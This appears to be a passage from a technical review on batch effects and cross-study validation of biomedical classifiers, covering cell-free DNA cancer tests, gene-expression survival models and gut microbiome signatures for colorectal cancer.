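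The standard GC correction fits a smooth curve that relates each region's count to its GC content within a sample, then removes that trend. ONION, the team's own method, does not require such knowledge of the cause. For a single confounder, it weights every region by its covariance with the confounder:

w = XᵀY / ‖XᵀY‖

X is the centred table of counts and Y holds the confounder's values. Each sample's score is the weighted sum of its counts, given by Xw. The method multiplies this score by the weights and subtracts the result from the sample's counts. Afterwards, no region has any covariance with the confounder in the training data. Because the weights are fixed after training, a laboratory can correct a new sample without knowing its level of GC bias.

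The subtraction can also remove disease signal, because a region that truly responds to cancer will covary with the confounder whenever cancer and the confounder are correlated. In these experiments the subtraction helped more than it hurt, but the researchers knew exactly which confounder to measure, which is often not the case with biobank samples.

### Tests on separately collected samples

Some studies still rely on random splits. *An ultra-sensitive assay using cell-free DNA fragmentomics for multi-cancer early detection* reports a test developed on 971 people with liver, colorectal or lung cancer and 243 healthy volunteers. The researchers divided the participants at random into equal training and test sets. Random splits reveal little about whether a classifier relies on collection site.

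As a stronger precaution, the 2023 study *Integrative modeling of tumor genomes and epigenomes for enhanced cancer diagnosis* sequenced 3,366 samples on two platforms, trained its classifier on the larger of two batches and validated it on the other. It also used 422 public samples from the developers of DELFI, an earlier test based on fragment patterns. A classifier that had learned only the training batch's signature should do badly in this design. A classifier could still benefit from a shortcut present in both batches, for instance if the patients in both came from the same clinics and the controls from the same biobank.

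A prospective study avoids that weakness by recruiting people before anyone knows who has cancer, so staff have no reason to treat the blood of future patients differently. Differences between sites can still matter if cancer is more common at some of them, but the design removes the strong link between diagnosis and sample source found in a typical case-control collection. *Efficacy of cell-free DNA methylation-based blood test for colorectal cancer screening* describes ColonSecure, a test whose developers built it on case-control samples, then evaluated it in a prospective cohort of people at high risk and analysed possible confounding factors.

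### Corrections for GC bias

Because GC bias has a known cause, researchers can correct it without using diagnosis or batch labels. Newer methods work at a finer scale than whole regions. *GCfix* estimates the bias separately for different fragment lengths, and *GCparagon* (Spiegl, Kapidzic and colleagues, 2023) corrects it fragment by fragment.

There is some evidence that GC correction removes batch differences. *A Deep-Learning Pipeline for TSS Coverage Imputation From Shallow Cell-Free DNA Sequencing* applied GC correction to prenatal tests from several experimental batches, and the visible differences between the batches shrank. Samples that the laboratory had enriched for fetal DNA remained distinct from the rest, so the correction had not erased that biological difference. This is a lenient test of whether the correction preserves biological signal, because an early tumour would probably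 leave a much fainter trace than deliberate enrichment.

GC correction also does not remove other effects of handling. The Freenome colorectal study had already applied it, and its AUC still fell when the team balanced the institutions.

### Optimal transport between laboratory protocols

*DAGIP* attempts a broader correction using optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving one set of points onto another over the shortest total distance. Suppose a laboratory measures two samples with one protocol and gets 1 and 4. A second protocol adds 2 to each value, giving 3 and 6. Matching each sample to its nearest neighbour would wrongly pair the 4 with the 3. Optimal transport compares the total distance for each set of pairs. Moving 1 to 3 and 4 to 6 gives 2 + 2 = 4, while moving 1 to 6 and 4 to 3 gives 5 + 1 = 6, so the method chooses the correct pairs.

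Passemiers and colleagues apply this idea to whole profiles. They calculate the distance between every profile from one protocol and every profile from the other, then match the two groups so that the total distance is as small as possible. They then train a neural network to shift each profile towards its matches. The trained network can correct new samples one at a time. It adjusts the original measurements, such as fragment counts, so researchers can inspect what has changed.

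Among the 66 women with two profiles each, optimal transport alone raised the number of correct pairs from 13 to 41. The setting was favourable because every profile had exactly one true partner in the other group. On samples held out from training, the full method paired 64.4% correctly, compared with 56.7% without correction, averaged over several changes of kit, adapter, sequencer and laboratory. A much simpler method, which gives each feature the same average and spread under both protocols, paired 63.8% correctly, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

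The results for cancer detection were similar. The team trained classifiers for three blood cancers, ovarian cancer and breast cancer on samples from more than one protocol. The average AUC across the five cancers was 0.659 without correction, 0.854 with *DAGIP* and 0.862 with the simple method. *DAGIP* did slightly better on a measure that depends on the cut-off between positive and negative calls. No method worked well for ovarian cancer. Dryclean, designed to separate biological signal from background noise, lowered the average AUC to 0.589, apparently because it removed much of the cancer signal as well.

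The stronger argument for *DAGIP* is that it alters the tumour's own signal less. Two laboratories had both sequenced the same 64 ovarian cancer samples. Within the same laboratory's data, the simple method changed at least 20% of the results for chromosome gains and losses, and *DAGIP* changed fewer. But at least 30% of the results still differed between the two laboratories under every method, and *DAGIP*'s advantage over the simple method on this comparison was not significant.

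*eLife*'s assessment of an earlier version, *Alleviating cell-free DNA sequencing biases with optimal transport*, called for comparisons with other algorithms and for datasets that would show broad applicability. The 2025 paper largely meets that request by including several competing methods and five cancers. Its comparisons also show that a much simpler correction achieves most of the gain in cancer detection.

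Passemiers and colleagues warn that correcting one group's data to match another's can produce a purely artificial match if the groups are unrelated. If one protocol was used only for patients and the other only for healthy people, the correction can remove the disease signal along with the protocol's effect. They recommend matching the groups for age, sex and cancer subtype, and ideally sequencing the same samples under both protocols. They consider such paired samples, which archived collections rarely include, necessary for clinical validation of the correction.

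Wang and colleagues tried to remove differences between whole studies instead, using a version of ComBat designed for counts. The correction reduced the clustering of end motifs by study among the 430 healthy samples. To check whether it also removed signs of cancer, they added 752 cancer patients and grouped them by estimated share of tumour DNA (below 3%, 3–10% and above 10%). They report that the cancer signals remained, but caution that patients with little tumour DNA differ only subtly from healthy people, so whether to use the correction depends on the study. Most early cancers would fall into the group below 3%.

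## Validation across studies and the loss of accuracy it reveals

The platelet and ALS classifiers lost accuracy on samples from other hospitals or countries, but each test used only one or two outside collections. For common cancers, public databases hold many studies of the same question. Researchers can train on some and test on others in every combination to see how much accuracy a method usually loses and which studies cause the loss.

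### The cross-study matrix

To build a cross-study matrix, the analyst trains a classifier on study i, tests it on study j, and enters its accuracy in row i and column j of a square table. The diagonal entries, where i and j are the same study, come from ordinary cross-validation within that study. With S studies, two averages summarise the table:

within-study average = (sum of the diagonal entries) / S

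cross-study average = (sum of all other entries) / (S × (S − 1))

The difference between a classifier's within-study and cross-study accuracy estimates how much accuracy it loses when applied to a new study. The table below gives invented AUCs for three studies, with leave-one-study-out validation in the last row.

| Training data (invented example) | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
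| Study A | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Study B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Study C | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| The other two studies | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The average score falls by 0.17, from 0.90 within studies to 0.73 across studies. Study C has the highest cross-validated score, but its model does worst on the other studies. The models from A and B work almost as well on C as on each other, so C's patients and diagnoses seem ordinary. We would expect this pattern if study C had processed its cases and controls in different batches. If every outside model had failed on C while C's own model worked on A and B, a problem that makes C a poor test set, such as unreliable diagnoses, would be more likely.

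Leave-one-study-out validation gives an average of 0.77 in this example. Its scores are lowest when A or B is held out because C is then in the training data, so an analyst might wrongly suspect A or B. The matrix is better for locating a problem study, but leaving one study out better indicates how the final classifier will perform, because researchers usually train that classifier on all their data. *Machine learning approaches to predict lupus disease activity from gene expression data* used the matrix design, training on each of three studies and testing on the other two, alongside random ten-fold cross-validation.

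The two designs also expose different shortcuts. Leaving studies out of pooled data exposes reliance on differences between studies. The matrix exposes reliance on batches within a study, such as its hospitals and plates, because each diagonal entry involves a single study and only batches within that study can inflate it.

### Early practice

In a 2011 survey of validation practice, Castaldi and colleagues found that molecular classifiers were often much less accurate on independent data than in cross-validation. Researchers sometimes attributed this gap to errors in the cross-validation, such as selecting features on the whole dataset. Bernau (2014), in *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data*, argues that even strict cross-validation can overestimate accuracy, because studies differ in recruitment, patients, measurement technology and hidden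 biases.

*Incorporating higher-order representative features improves prediction in network-based cancer prognosis analysis* (2011) analysed six studies but used only cross-validation rather than testing across studies, because no studies could be established as fully comparable. That is a good reason to interpret a cross-study score cautiously, but the test would still have been informative, because a hospital that adopts a classifier cannot be sure its samples are comparable either.

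*Machine Learning for Multi-Omics Characterization of Blood Cancers*, a 2025 review, reports that 82% of studies used Monte Carlo cross-validation, an internal validation method that repeatedly splits the data at random, and that external validation was less common.

### Breast cancer survival in eight studies

Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014) computed the whole matrix for eight breast cancer studies in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*. They used gene expression to predict how long a patient would live without the cancer spreading to distant organs. Bernau's thesis gives the detailed results.

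The team included only tumours with oestrogen receptors, 1,555 in total, with 57 to 507 per study. All the measurements came from closely related microarrays by one manufacturer, so differences in technology were probably modest. The patients differed more. Even among the four studies whose patients had received no hormone therapy or chemotherapy after surgery, the time until survival fell to 75% ranged from 44 to 151 months, and Bernau finds such differences hard to explain. Before training, the team removed samples that appeared in two of the datasets, dropped the half of the genes that varied least and rescaled the rest.

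They compared the lasso with five other algorithms that also calculate a patient's risk as a weighted sum of gene levels. Ridge regression keeps all the genes but shrinks their weights, while CoxBoost builds up its weights in many small steps. SuperPC uses the main patterns of variation among genes related to survival, and Unicox relies mainly on each gene's separate association with survival. PlusMinus gives every gene a weight of the same size and uses the data only to choose whether it is positive or negative.

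The C-index was about 0.06 higher in four-fold cross-validation within studies than in validation across studies. Bernau illustrates the size of this gap with a population divided equally into high-risk and low-risk patients. A model that identified the two groups perfectly would have a C-index of 0.62 if the high-risk patients' hazard (their risk at any given moment) were 2.7 times that of the low-risk patients, and 0.68 if it were 5.4 times.

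Neither a shortage of training data nor a uniform shift in a gene's measurements can explain the gap. Each model tested on another study was trained on all the patients in its training study, while the models in four-fold cross-validation were trained on only three quarters of them. A uniform shift would not change the C-index, which, like the AUC, depends only on the order of the scores.

### The ranking of algorithms

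If cross-validation inflated every algorithm's score equally, researchers could still use it to choose the best algorithm. To test this, Bernau and colleagues simulated 1,000 collections of studies for which they knew the correct ranking. For each collection, they drew eight times at random from the eight real studies, took 150 patients from each study drawn, and generated survival times from a model fitted to that study. The average C-index was about 0.65 in cross-validation and 0.55 across studies.

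The next table compares the algorithms' true ranks with their median ranks under each scheme, based on average C-indices. The median ranks can tie.

| Algorithm | True rank | Cross-study validation | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PlusMinus | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SuperPC | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Unicox | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| CoxBoost | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lasso | 6 | 6 | 5 |

CoxBoost's rank changed most, from a true rank of fifth to third in cross-validation. The lasso did poorly under both schemes, although it had resisted batch effects fairly well in the colon cancer simulations described earlier. Breast cancer survival may depend on many genes with weak effects, in which case the lasso loses accuracy by discarding most of them.

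The comparison favours cross-study validation somewhat, because the team defined the true ranking by average performance in other studies. This is the right target for a classifier meant for new hospitals. A researcher who wanted to predict survival only in the original hospitals could reasonably prefer the other ranking.

In the real data, how closely the two schemes agreed on the ranking of algorithms depended on how the team summarised the matrix. With the median C-index, the schemes had a rank correlation of 0.6, meaning they put 12 of the 15 pairs of algorithms in the same order. With the upper quartile, the correlation was 0.07, or 8 of the 15 pairs. With the mean, both schemes ranked SuperPC first. In the simulations, the algorithms differed much less from one another than the two schemes did, so choosing the wrong algorithm would reduce accuracy only slightly. The evidence that cross-validation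 inflates the C-index is therefore stronger and more important than the evidence that it ranks algorithms wrongly.

### Outlying studies

Two of the eight breast cancer studies, one from California and one from Memorial Sloan Kettering, had cross-study C-indices of about 0.5 for ridge regression, both as training sets and as test sets. They were the two smallest studies and the only ones in which patients had received treatment other than hormone therapy after surgery. Their small size could explain why models trained on them did badly, but not why models trained on larger studies failed to predict survival in these two. Differences in treatment or undetected batch effects could explain both results.

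A single average hides such studies. Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods*, therefore group the studies before comparing algorithms. They first resample the patients within each study many times and recalculate the matrix, to see how much each entry varies by chance. They then fit a model in which each entry depends only on the groups of its training and test studies, plus chance variation:

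accuracy from study i to study j = average for their two groups + chance variation

Studies whose rows and columns are similar tend to fall into the same group, and the data determine the number of groups. In the invented example, A and B would probably form one group and C another if the studies were large enough. Trippa and colleagues leave the diagonal out of the analysis because batch effects or other systematic errors might inflate it.

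They argue that a good algorithm need not predict well across geographical areas if the disease depends on different genes in each and the training data come from only one. This is fair when comparing algorithms, but a company that wants to sell one test in both areas needs to know that the test fails in one, so the company should report results for all the groups. Dropping a study because the classifier failed on it would bring back the optimism that cross-study validation is meant to remove.

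Test datasets can differ as much as models do. Parmigiani (2018), in *Validation and Replicability of Prediction Algorithms in Oncology*, presents results from Waldron and colleagues for 14 published models of ovarian cancer survival in ten datasets. The hazard ratio, which is 1 when a model's score is unrelated to survival, averaged 1.81 across the models in the most favourable dataset and 1.04 in the least favourable. A team that validates its model in a single outside dataset could therefore get an encouraging or discouraging result largely because of which dataset it chose.

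### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A drop between cross-validation and a new study fits the loss of a batch shortcut, but it has other possible causes.

A different mix of patients can lower a test's accuracy in a new study, even if the test and its use of the molecular data stay the same. Suppose a blood test has an AUC of 0.95 for late-stage cancer and 0.75 for early-stage cancer. In a study where 80% of the cancers are late-stage, its overall AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. In a study where only 20% are late-stage, its overall AUC is 0.79. Reporting accuracy separately by stage would show that the drop comes from the mix of patients.

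Studies can also use different measurement platforms. A new platform may not measure some of the classifier's genes, or may measure them on a different scale, and rescaling cannot supply the missing measurements.

Training sets may also be smaller when whole studies are held out, as they were in the TCGA and cell-free DNA comparisons. *Measuring the Effect of Inter-Study Variability on Estimating Prediction Error* (2014) compares leave-one-study-out validation with random ten-fold cross-validation and uses a stratified training procedure to reduce bias from unequal sample numbers.

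Zhang, Bernau and colleagues (2018) tried to separate some of these causes in *The impact of different sources of heterogeneity on loss of accuracy from genomic prediction models*. They simulated collections of studies and made the studies more alike, either in one respect at a time or in several together. They balanced the patients' clinical characteristics, filtered the genes to reduce differences in how the genes vary together, and gave all the studies the same baseline hazard or the same model linking genes to survival. Parmigiani shows the comparison for both microarray and RNA sequencing data.

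Balancing the clinical characteristics and filtering the genes did little to close the gap, but using the same model in every study closed much of it. This suggests accuracy falls mainly because the same gene levels predict different outcomes in different studies, and less because the patients' recorded characteristics differ.

The result does not rule out batch shortcuts. If one hospital in a study treats sicker patients and also handles its samples differently, the genes affected by handling will predict survival only in that study. A model fitted to that study would include this false relationship, and replacing the model with one common to all the studies would remove it. Models fitted to small studies also differ by chance, so simulations based on them may exaggerate the true differences. In the simulations for the eight breast cancer studies, even the model used to generate one study's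 survival times did no better than chance in several others.

### Mismatched labels

A classifier can also lose accuracy because two studies define their classes differently. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to classify breast cancers by subtype, using gene expression from 958 patients in METABRIC, a large study that uses six subtypes. They then tested it on two collections that use PAM50, a standard with five. PAM50 has no claudin-low subtype, so every tumour the classifier labelled claudin-low counted as an error.

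The team corrected this without changing the classifier. They set the probability of claudin-low to zero for every tumour, rescaled the other five probabilities and took the highest.

| Test collection | Tumours | Accuracy, six classes allowed | Accuracy, five classes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA breast cancer | 987 | 73.76% | 79.74% |
| GSE21653 | 266 | 63.16% | 68.42% |

The change gave 59 more correct answers in the first collection and 14 more in the second. These gains come from a fairer evaluation, so a hospital that uses all six subtypes would see no improvement. Something else must explain the remaining errors, 20% and 32%. The team also adjusted the probabilities for the different proportions of subtypes in each collection, which raised accuracy to 80.65% and 74.06%. This made the probabilities more accurate but lowered the macro F1 score, which gives rare subtypes the same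 weight as common ones.

Liu, Min and colleagues chose the allowed subtypes from the PAM50 definition rather than from the labels in the test data, which would have let information about the answers into the evaluation. They tried and failed to infer the missing subtype from the classifier's predictions alone. One method still estimated that 7.5% of the tumours belonged to that subtype. Analysts therefore have to get the list of classes from a study's documentation.

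Removing a class from the output cannot fix every mismatch. In the team's simulations, the most damaging mismatch occurred when one study merged a subtype into a neighbouring one, for example by recording claudin-low tumours as basal-like. The classifier's prediction may then be correct and still not match the label.

The study also supports the finding that internal validation can favour the wrong model. Within METABRIC, combining gene expression with other kinds of data seemed to help. In a test on 694 patients that used only features shared by METABRIC and TCGA, no combination beat gene expression alone. The model that performed best internally had relied on 59 clinical features that the outside data lacked. No other hospital could run that model without collecting the same information, which is a stricter limit than a loss of accuracy.

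### Four workflows for ovarian cancer

Korkmaz's analysis of 14 ovarian cancer studies separates the effect of the split from two other influences on the reported AUC for three-year survival. Korkmaz added two workflows to the comparison of random and study-based splits described earlier. Each row in the table below differs from the row above in one respect.

| How the data were split | Genes used | Leaked features | AUC |
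|---|---|---|---|
| By study | Best 100 in each training set | No | 0.610 |
| By study | All 2,000 | No | 0.682 |
| Random five-fold | All 2,000 | No | 0.717 |
| Random five-fold | All 2,000 | Yes | 0.810 |

The leaked features, which Korkmaz added on purpose, were the average outcome in each patient's study, a copy of the patient's own outcome with random noise, and a summary of gene expression calculated from all the data at once. Korkmaz attributes 36% of the total difference of 0.200 to gene selection, 17% to the split and 47% to the leaked features. He cautions that the shares would have been different if he had altered the three factors in a different order.

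The shares also depend on choices that have little to do with ovarian cancer. Korkmaz chose how much noise to add to the copied outcome. The association score he reports implies that this feature alone had an AUC of 0.77. With half as much noise, its AUC would have been about 0.92, and leakage would have accounted for a much larger share. Korkmaz selected the 100 genes correctly, inside each training set, so the effect of gene selection is a real drop in performance rather than a bias. Only the 0.035 difference between the second and third rows measures how much random splitting overstates performance.

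The average outcome in each study is the most relevant leaked feature here, because it shows how useful it would be to recognise the study. Its association score corresponds to an AUC of 0.60, so study and survival are only weakly confounded in these data. This may be why holding out whole studies reduces accuracy so little. The loss could be far larger in collections where each study supplies mainly cases or mainly controls.

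Grouped splits do not protect against a feature that leaks the label. In a separate comparison, Korkmaz kept each batch within a single fold and repeated the split 20 times. The workflow with leaked features still had an average AUC of 0.791, compared with 0.611 for the workflow without them.

### When leaving studies out is too harsh or too lenient

Leave-one-study-out validation can underestimate the final classifier's accuracy when there are few studies, because the final classifier is trained on more data, from a wider range of laboratories and patients, than the classifiers tested during validation. If the studies are of equal size, it has 50% more training data with three studies but only 8% more with 14. Having more studies does not make random cross-validation safe, however, as Chang and Geman (2015) showed that the error rate across studies is higher than the rate in random cross-validation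 for any number of studies.

The test is also too harsh if the held-out study falls outside the classifier's intended use. A model for untreated patients may reasonably fail on patients who have had chemotherapy. Researchers should decide which studies to exclude before seeing the scores, since almost any study differs from the others in some way that could be used to excuse a poor score.

Overlap between studies makes cross-study validation too lenient. Two of the eight breast cancer datasets were combinations of smaller ones, and both included samples from a collection labelled TAM, so training on one and testing on the other is not a full test on a new source. In the ovarian data, near-duplicate profiles could have inflated the score under leave-one-study-out validation, because every pair Korkmaz counted under that scheme came from two different studies, one of them held out. Korkmaz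 argues that near-duplicates do not inflate the score because duplicates within a study stay together, but this does not apply to the pairs he counted.

The way researchers prepare test data can also make the test easier than real use. Liu, Min and colleagues replaced each gene's values with their ranks across all tumours in the same collection. A hospital testing its first patient has no such collection to rank against, and its later patients may include a different mix of subtypes.

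Finally, the held-out study may contain the same shortcut as the training studies, a weakness already noted for cell-free DNA tests. To detect this, researchers would need a study that collected blood from cases and controls in the same way.

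## Gut microbiome classifiers tested on new cohorts

Research groups in many countries have sequenced the bacteria in stool from people with the same diseases and published the data, so this field is well suited to the cross-study matrix. Colorectal cancer is the best-studied case, and a classifier for it trained on many cohorts (the groups of people recruited by each study) loses little accuracy on a new one. Classifiers for several other conditions do much worse on new cohorts, partly because laboratories measure gut bacteria differently and people in different places carry different bacteria.

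### From stool to a table of species

A laboratory breaks open the bacterial cells in a stool sample, extracts their DNA and sequences it in one of two ways. Amplicon sequencing reads part of one gene, the 16S rRNA gene, which all bacteria carry in slightly different versions. It is cheap but often identifies only a bacterium's genus, a group of related species. Shotgun sequencing reads fragments of all the DNA in the sample, and software assigns them to species by comparing them with known genomes.

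The number of fragments the machine reads is a poor measure of how many bacteria the stool contained, so researchers usually convert the counts to proportions. Because the proportions must add up to 100%, a change in the amount of one species also changes the shares of the others. If a gut holds 50 units of species A, 30 of B and 20 of C, and A doubles, B's share falls from 30% to 20% although its amount has not changed.

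Most entries in the table are small or zero. *Melody*, a paper on combining microbiome studies, analysed 849 species in 574 stool samples from five colorectal cancer studies, and only 401 of the species were present in at least 20% of the samples. Abundances also vary more from person to person than simple count models predict. *Composite quantile regression approach to batch effect correction in microbiome data* lists both this variation and the zeros among the reasons batch effects do so much harm in microbiome data.

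A zero can mean that a species is absent or that the laboratory did not read enough DNA to find it. If one in 10,000 DNA fragments comes from a species, a laboratory that reads 10,000 fragments per sample will detect it in 63% of such samples, and one that reads 50,000 will detect it in more than 99%. In some of the five colorectal studies, sequencing depth differed significantly between patients and controls, so a classifier could use the detection of rare species as a shortcut.

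### Differences that arise in the laboratory

Bacteria differ in how easily they release their DNA, and extraction kits differ in how well they break open each kind. Later steps also favour some species over others. McLaren, Willis and Callahan proposed a simple model of these distortions. It resembles the model of cell-free DNA fragments described earlier, except that the yield of each step depends on the species instead of the fragment length. *Processing-bias correction with DEBIAS-M improves cross-study generalization of microbiome-based prediction models* (Austin, Brown Kav and colleagues, 2024) describes the model and builds on it.

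The next table shows an invented example in which a kit recovers species A four times as efficiently as B and C.

| Species | True share, healthy person | True share, patient | Measured share, healthy person | Measured share, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 31% | 73% |
| B | 30% | 36% | 23% | 16% |
| C | 60% | 24% | 46% | 11% |

Species B is more common in the patient, but the measurements show the opposite, because the kit exaggerates A and the patient has much more of it. A study with a different kit could find the true direction and seem to contradict the first. Using the same kit everywhere would help a classifier even though the measurements would still be wrong, because the same stool would give roughly the same profile in every laboratory.

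Extraction is only one source of such differences. In *DNA reference reagents isolate biases in microbiome profiling* (2025), 23 laboratories profiled the same two mixtures of DNA from 20 common gut bacteria. Because they started from DNA, any disagreement between their results had to come from sequencing or software. The paper argues for wider use of such mixtures, which would let a laboratory measure its own biases directly.

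Processing the data with the same software does not remove the differences between studies either. Gibbons, Duvallet and Alm (2018), in *Correcting for batch effects in case-control microbiome studies*, used one pipeline to process the raw data from three colorectal cancer studies that had sequenced the same region of the 16S gene. They grouped sequences that were at least 97% identical, as a stand-in for species. Of 1,021 such groups, 681 still differed significantly between the healthy controls of two of the studies.

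The controls in the third study closely resembled those in one of the other two. These two studies drew on the same group of people but processed the samples separately, so the resemblance suggests that many of the 681 differences come from the people rather than the laboratory. The evidence is weak because the two studies also shared three authors and may have used similar methods.

### Differences between populations

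Dividing a stool sample between laboratories would isolate the technical differences, as the shared cell lines did for RNA. Differences that appear only when the laboratories use their own patients may be real, caused by diet, medication, age or place of residence. Even healthy people vary widely. Lloyd-Price, Abu-Ali and Huttenhower (2016), in *The healthy human microbiome*, note that only a third of the genes in the human microbiome occur in a majority of healthy individuals.

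In 2018, He and colleagues reported that among 7,009 people in 14 districts of one Chinese province, location was more strongly associated with gut bacteria than any other characteristic they examined. Their classifiers for metabolic disease, developed in one district, failed in others. Since all the samples belonged to one project, differences in laboratory methods are an unlikely explanation.

Colorectal cancer has regional patterns too. *Metagenomic Signatures of Colorectal Cancer in the Jordanian Population* describes differences between Chinese, Japanese and European cohorts and attributes them to fibre and meat intake, antibiotic use and other habits. *Large-scale microbiome study identifies robust colorectal cancer signature*, a European Molecular Biology Laboratory report on a 2026 analysis of 27 studies, says that some kinds of *Fusobacterium*, a bacterium often linked to the disease,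 occur almost exclusively in cancer patients from Asia. A classifier that relied on them would miss patients elsewhere, even if every laboratory had worked carefully.

Technical and real differences between cohorts both reduce accuracy in a new cohort. Technical differences are artefacts, so they can be removed without losing anything of interest. But a real difference may be part of how the disease appears in a population, and forcing two populations to look alike could erase it, so it is safer to train on people from both.

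A classifier can also use a real biological difference other than the disease as a shortcut. Gut bacteria change with age, and cancer patients are often older than the controls. *Gut microbiome biomarkers for colorectal cancer detection*, a systematic review from 2026, found that studies with a larger age gap between patients and controls reported higher AUCs. Some of the published accuracy therefore probably reflects age and would disappear in a screening programme where participants are of similar age.

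*Towards standardized gut microbiota diagnostics* describes an index of microbial imbalance calibrated on healthy Scandinavians. The index's values stayed stable in healthy cohorts from several other countries. This suggests that it would give few false positives abroad, but healthy cohorts can't show whether it detects disease there.

### Colorectal cancer from one cohort to another

In 2016 Pasolli and colleagues pooled 2,424 samples from eight studies of several diseases. Some of their classifiers were less accurate in a second study than in cross-validation within the first. In 2019 two teams focused on colorectal cancer. Wirbel and colleagues combined eight studies with 768 samples and found 29 species that were consistently more common in patients. They reported that signatures from single studies kept their accuracy in other studies, and that training on several studies improved it.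 Thomas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training on several cohorts.

Piccinno, Thompson and colleagues (2025) added six new cohorts to 12 public ones in *Pooled analysis of 3,741 stool metagenomes from 18 cohorts*. The combined samples came from 1,471 people with colorectal cancer, 702 with adenomas (benign growths that can become cancer) and 1,568 controls. The team tested cancer classifiers in the three ways shown below.

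| Training data | Test data | Average AUC | Spread across cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cohort | The same cohort, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| One cohort | A different cohort | About 0.72 | Standard deviation 0.11 |
| All cohorts but one | The cohort left out | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.97 |

The drop from 0.87 to 0.72 is large, and a shortage of training data cannot explain it, because the classifier learned from a single cohort in both cases. The drop suggests that Wirbel and colleagues' conclusion about single studies was too optimistic. Training on all the other cohorts reversed most of it.

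The remaining gap of 0.02 may understate the effect of cohort differences. If the 16 cohorts were equal in size, a classifier tested on the one left out would have 15 times as much training data as a single cohort provides, and the extra data may offset part of the loss from moving to a new cohort. The spread also matters to a hospital, because its patients might resemble the cohort with an AUC of 0.71.

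An earlier analysis averaged 0.81 with one cohort left out. Piccinno and colleagues had more cohorts and newer software that recognises more species, so the rise to 0.85 has at least two possible causes.

Classifiers based on gut fungi and viruses also perform worse in new cohorts. The review *Gut microbiome in colorectal cancer* lists a signature of 14 fungi that had an AUC of 0.93 in the Chinese cohort where it was discovered, 0.82 in a second Chinese cohort and 0.74 in patients from Germany and France. The first drop occurred within China and could come from choosing the fungi that best fitted the original data. The second could come from differences in region, laboratory methods or both. The AUC of a US signature of 22 viral groups fell from 0.80 to between 0.71 and 0.76 in Chinese and European cohorts.

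### Why more cohorts help

In each cohort, some associations with cancer are caused by the disease and appear everywhere, while others come from that cohort's patients, diet or laboratory. Suppose a species is on average 0.3 standard deviations more common in cancer, but this difference varies between cohorts with a standard deviation of 0.6. The species will then appear less common in cancer in 31% of cohorts, even if each cohort is very large. Averaging the difference over 15 cohorts partly cancels this variation and reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 / √15 = 0.15, so the average has the wrong sign only 3% of the time.

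Extra training cohorts also make it more likely that the training data include a kit or diet similar to the new cohort's. They help less if they share a flaw, for instance if most research teams collected patients' stool after a bowel cleanse and controls' stool without one.

The method works for colorectal cancer because patients in different cohorts share a microbial signal. *Taxonomic and functional profiling of fecal metagenomes* compared ten datasets and found nine species that were more common in patients in every dataset, but only two that were less common in every dataset.

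Several of the shared species normally live in the mouth. Piccinno and colleagues defined oral species as those present in more than 20% of mouth samples but less than 5% of stool samples from healthy people. The average AUC on a left-out cohort was 0.83 with these species alone and 0.79 with all the others, so the other species are also informative. Because oral species are rare in healthy stool, ordinary differences in diet may affect their presence less than they affect the balance of common gut species.

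Piccinno and colleagues also tested a classifier, trained on the other studies to recognise cancer, on patients with advanced cancer from a single trial. The original tumour was still in place in 95 of them, and surgeons had removed it in 68. The classifier separated these two groups with an AUC of 0.78. A difference between studies could not have produced this result, which is good evidence that the classifier responds to something about the tumour. However, surgery and the treatment around it could also have changed the patients' gut bacteria, so the tumour may not account for all of the difference.

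Coarser taxonomic categories may transfer better than finer ones. In a master's thesis on colorectal cancer classifiers trained on several cohorts, Toleshov (2026) found that genus-level features gave AUCs about 0.07 higher on the test sets than species-level features. Related species can replace each other in different regions, and adding them together also leaves fewer zeros in the data. However, a genus may combine a species linked to cancer with a harmless one.

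*Meta-analysis reveals microbiome signatures for colorectal cancer* (Pekel, Karcher and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to 6,779 samples from 27 studies. It combined shotgun and amplicon data and found signatures that carried over between studies and between the two sequencing methods. The signatures were also nearly identical in early-onset and late-onset cancer.

The classifiers transfer well to new cohorts, but according to EMBL they did not match the faecal immunochemical test, an existing screening test that detects blood in stool. Most of the evidence also comes from people whose diagnosis was already known. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) found moderate performance in studies that were mostly retrospective and had little external validation.

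### Conditions that transfer less well

Screening for adenomas would be valuable because doctors can remove them before they become cancer. Piccinno and colleagues found no strong difference between the gut bacteria of people with adenomas and those of controls. In the 2026 analysis, classifiers trained on adenomas performed unevenly across cohorts. Because the signal is so weak, even a small difference between laboratories could determine the result.

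Classifiers failed more clearly for HIV infection. Austin and colleagues used amplicon data from 17 studies with 1,032 participants, and trained a logistic regression on all but one study, leaving out each study in turn. The median AUC on the left-out study was 0.50, and half of the studies had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.53. The same simple method scored 0.58 for colorectal cancer, far below the 0.85 in Piccinno and colleagues' analysis. The choice of classifier therefore matters a great deal here, and another classifier might do better than 0.50 for HIV without correction.

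The many studies of obesity and the gut microbiome have produced few consistent findings. Gibbons and colleagues compared lean and obese people in 11 studies and found 36 genera that differed significantly in at least one. Six differed consistently in two or more studies, and none in all 11. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because a study with only ten obese and ten lean participants, the smallest of the 11, will miss most real differences. Even for colorectal cancer, no genus differed significantly in all four studies they examined.

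### Percentile normalisation

Gibbons and colleagues proposed a correction called percentile normalisation, which compares each patient with the controls in the same study. If a patient has more of a species than 75 of the 100 controls, the method replaces the patient's measurement with 75. If another study's kit recovers three times as much DNA from that species, it does so for patients and controls alike, so the percentile stays roughly the same. The method also converts each control's measurement to a percentile among the controls, and researchers can then pool the studies.

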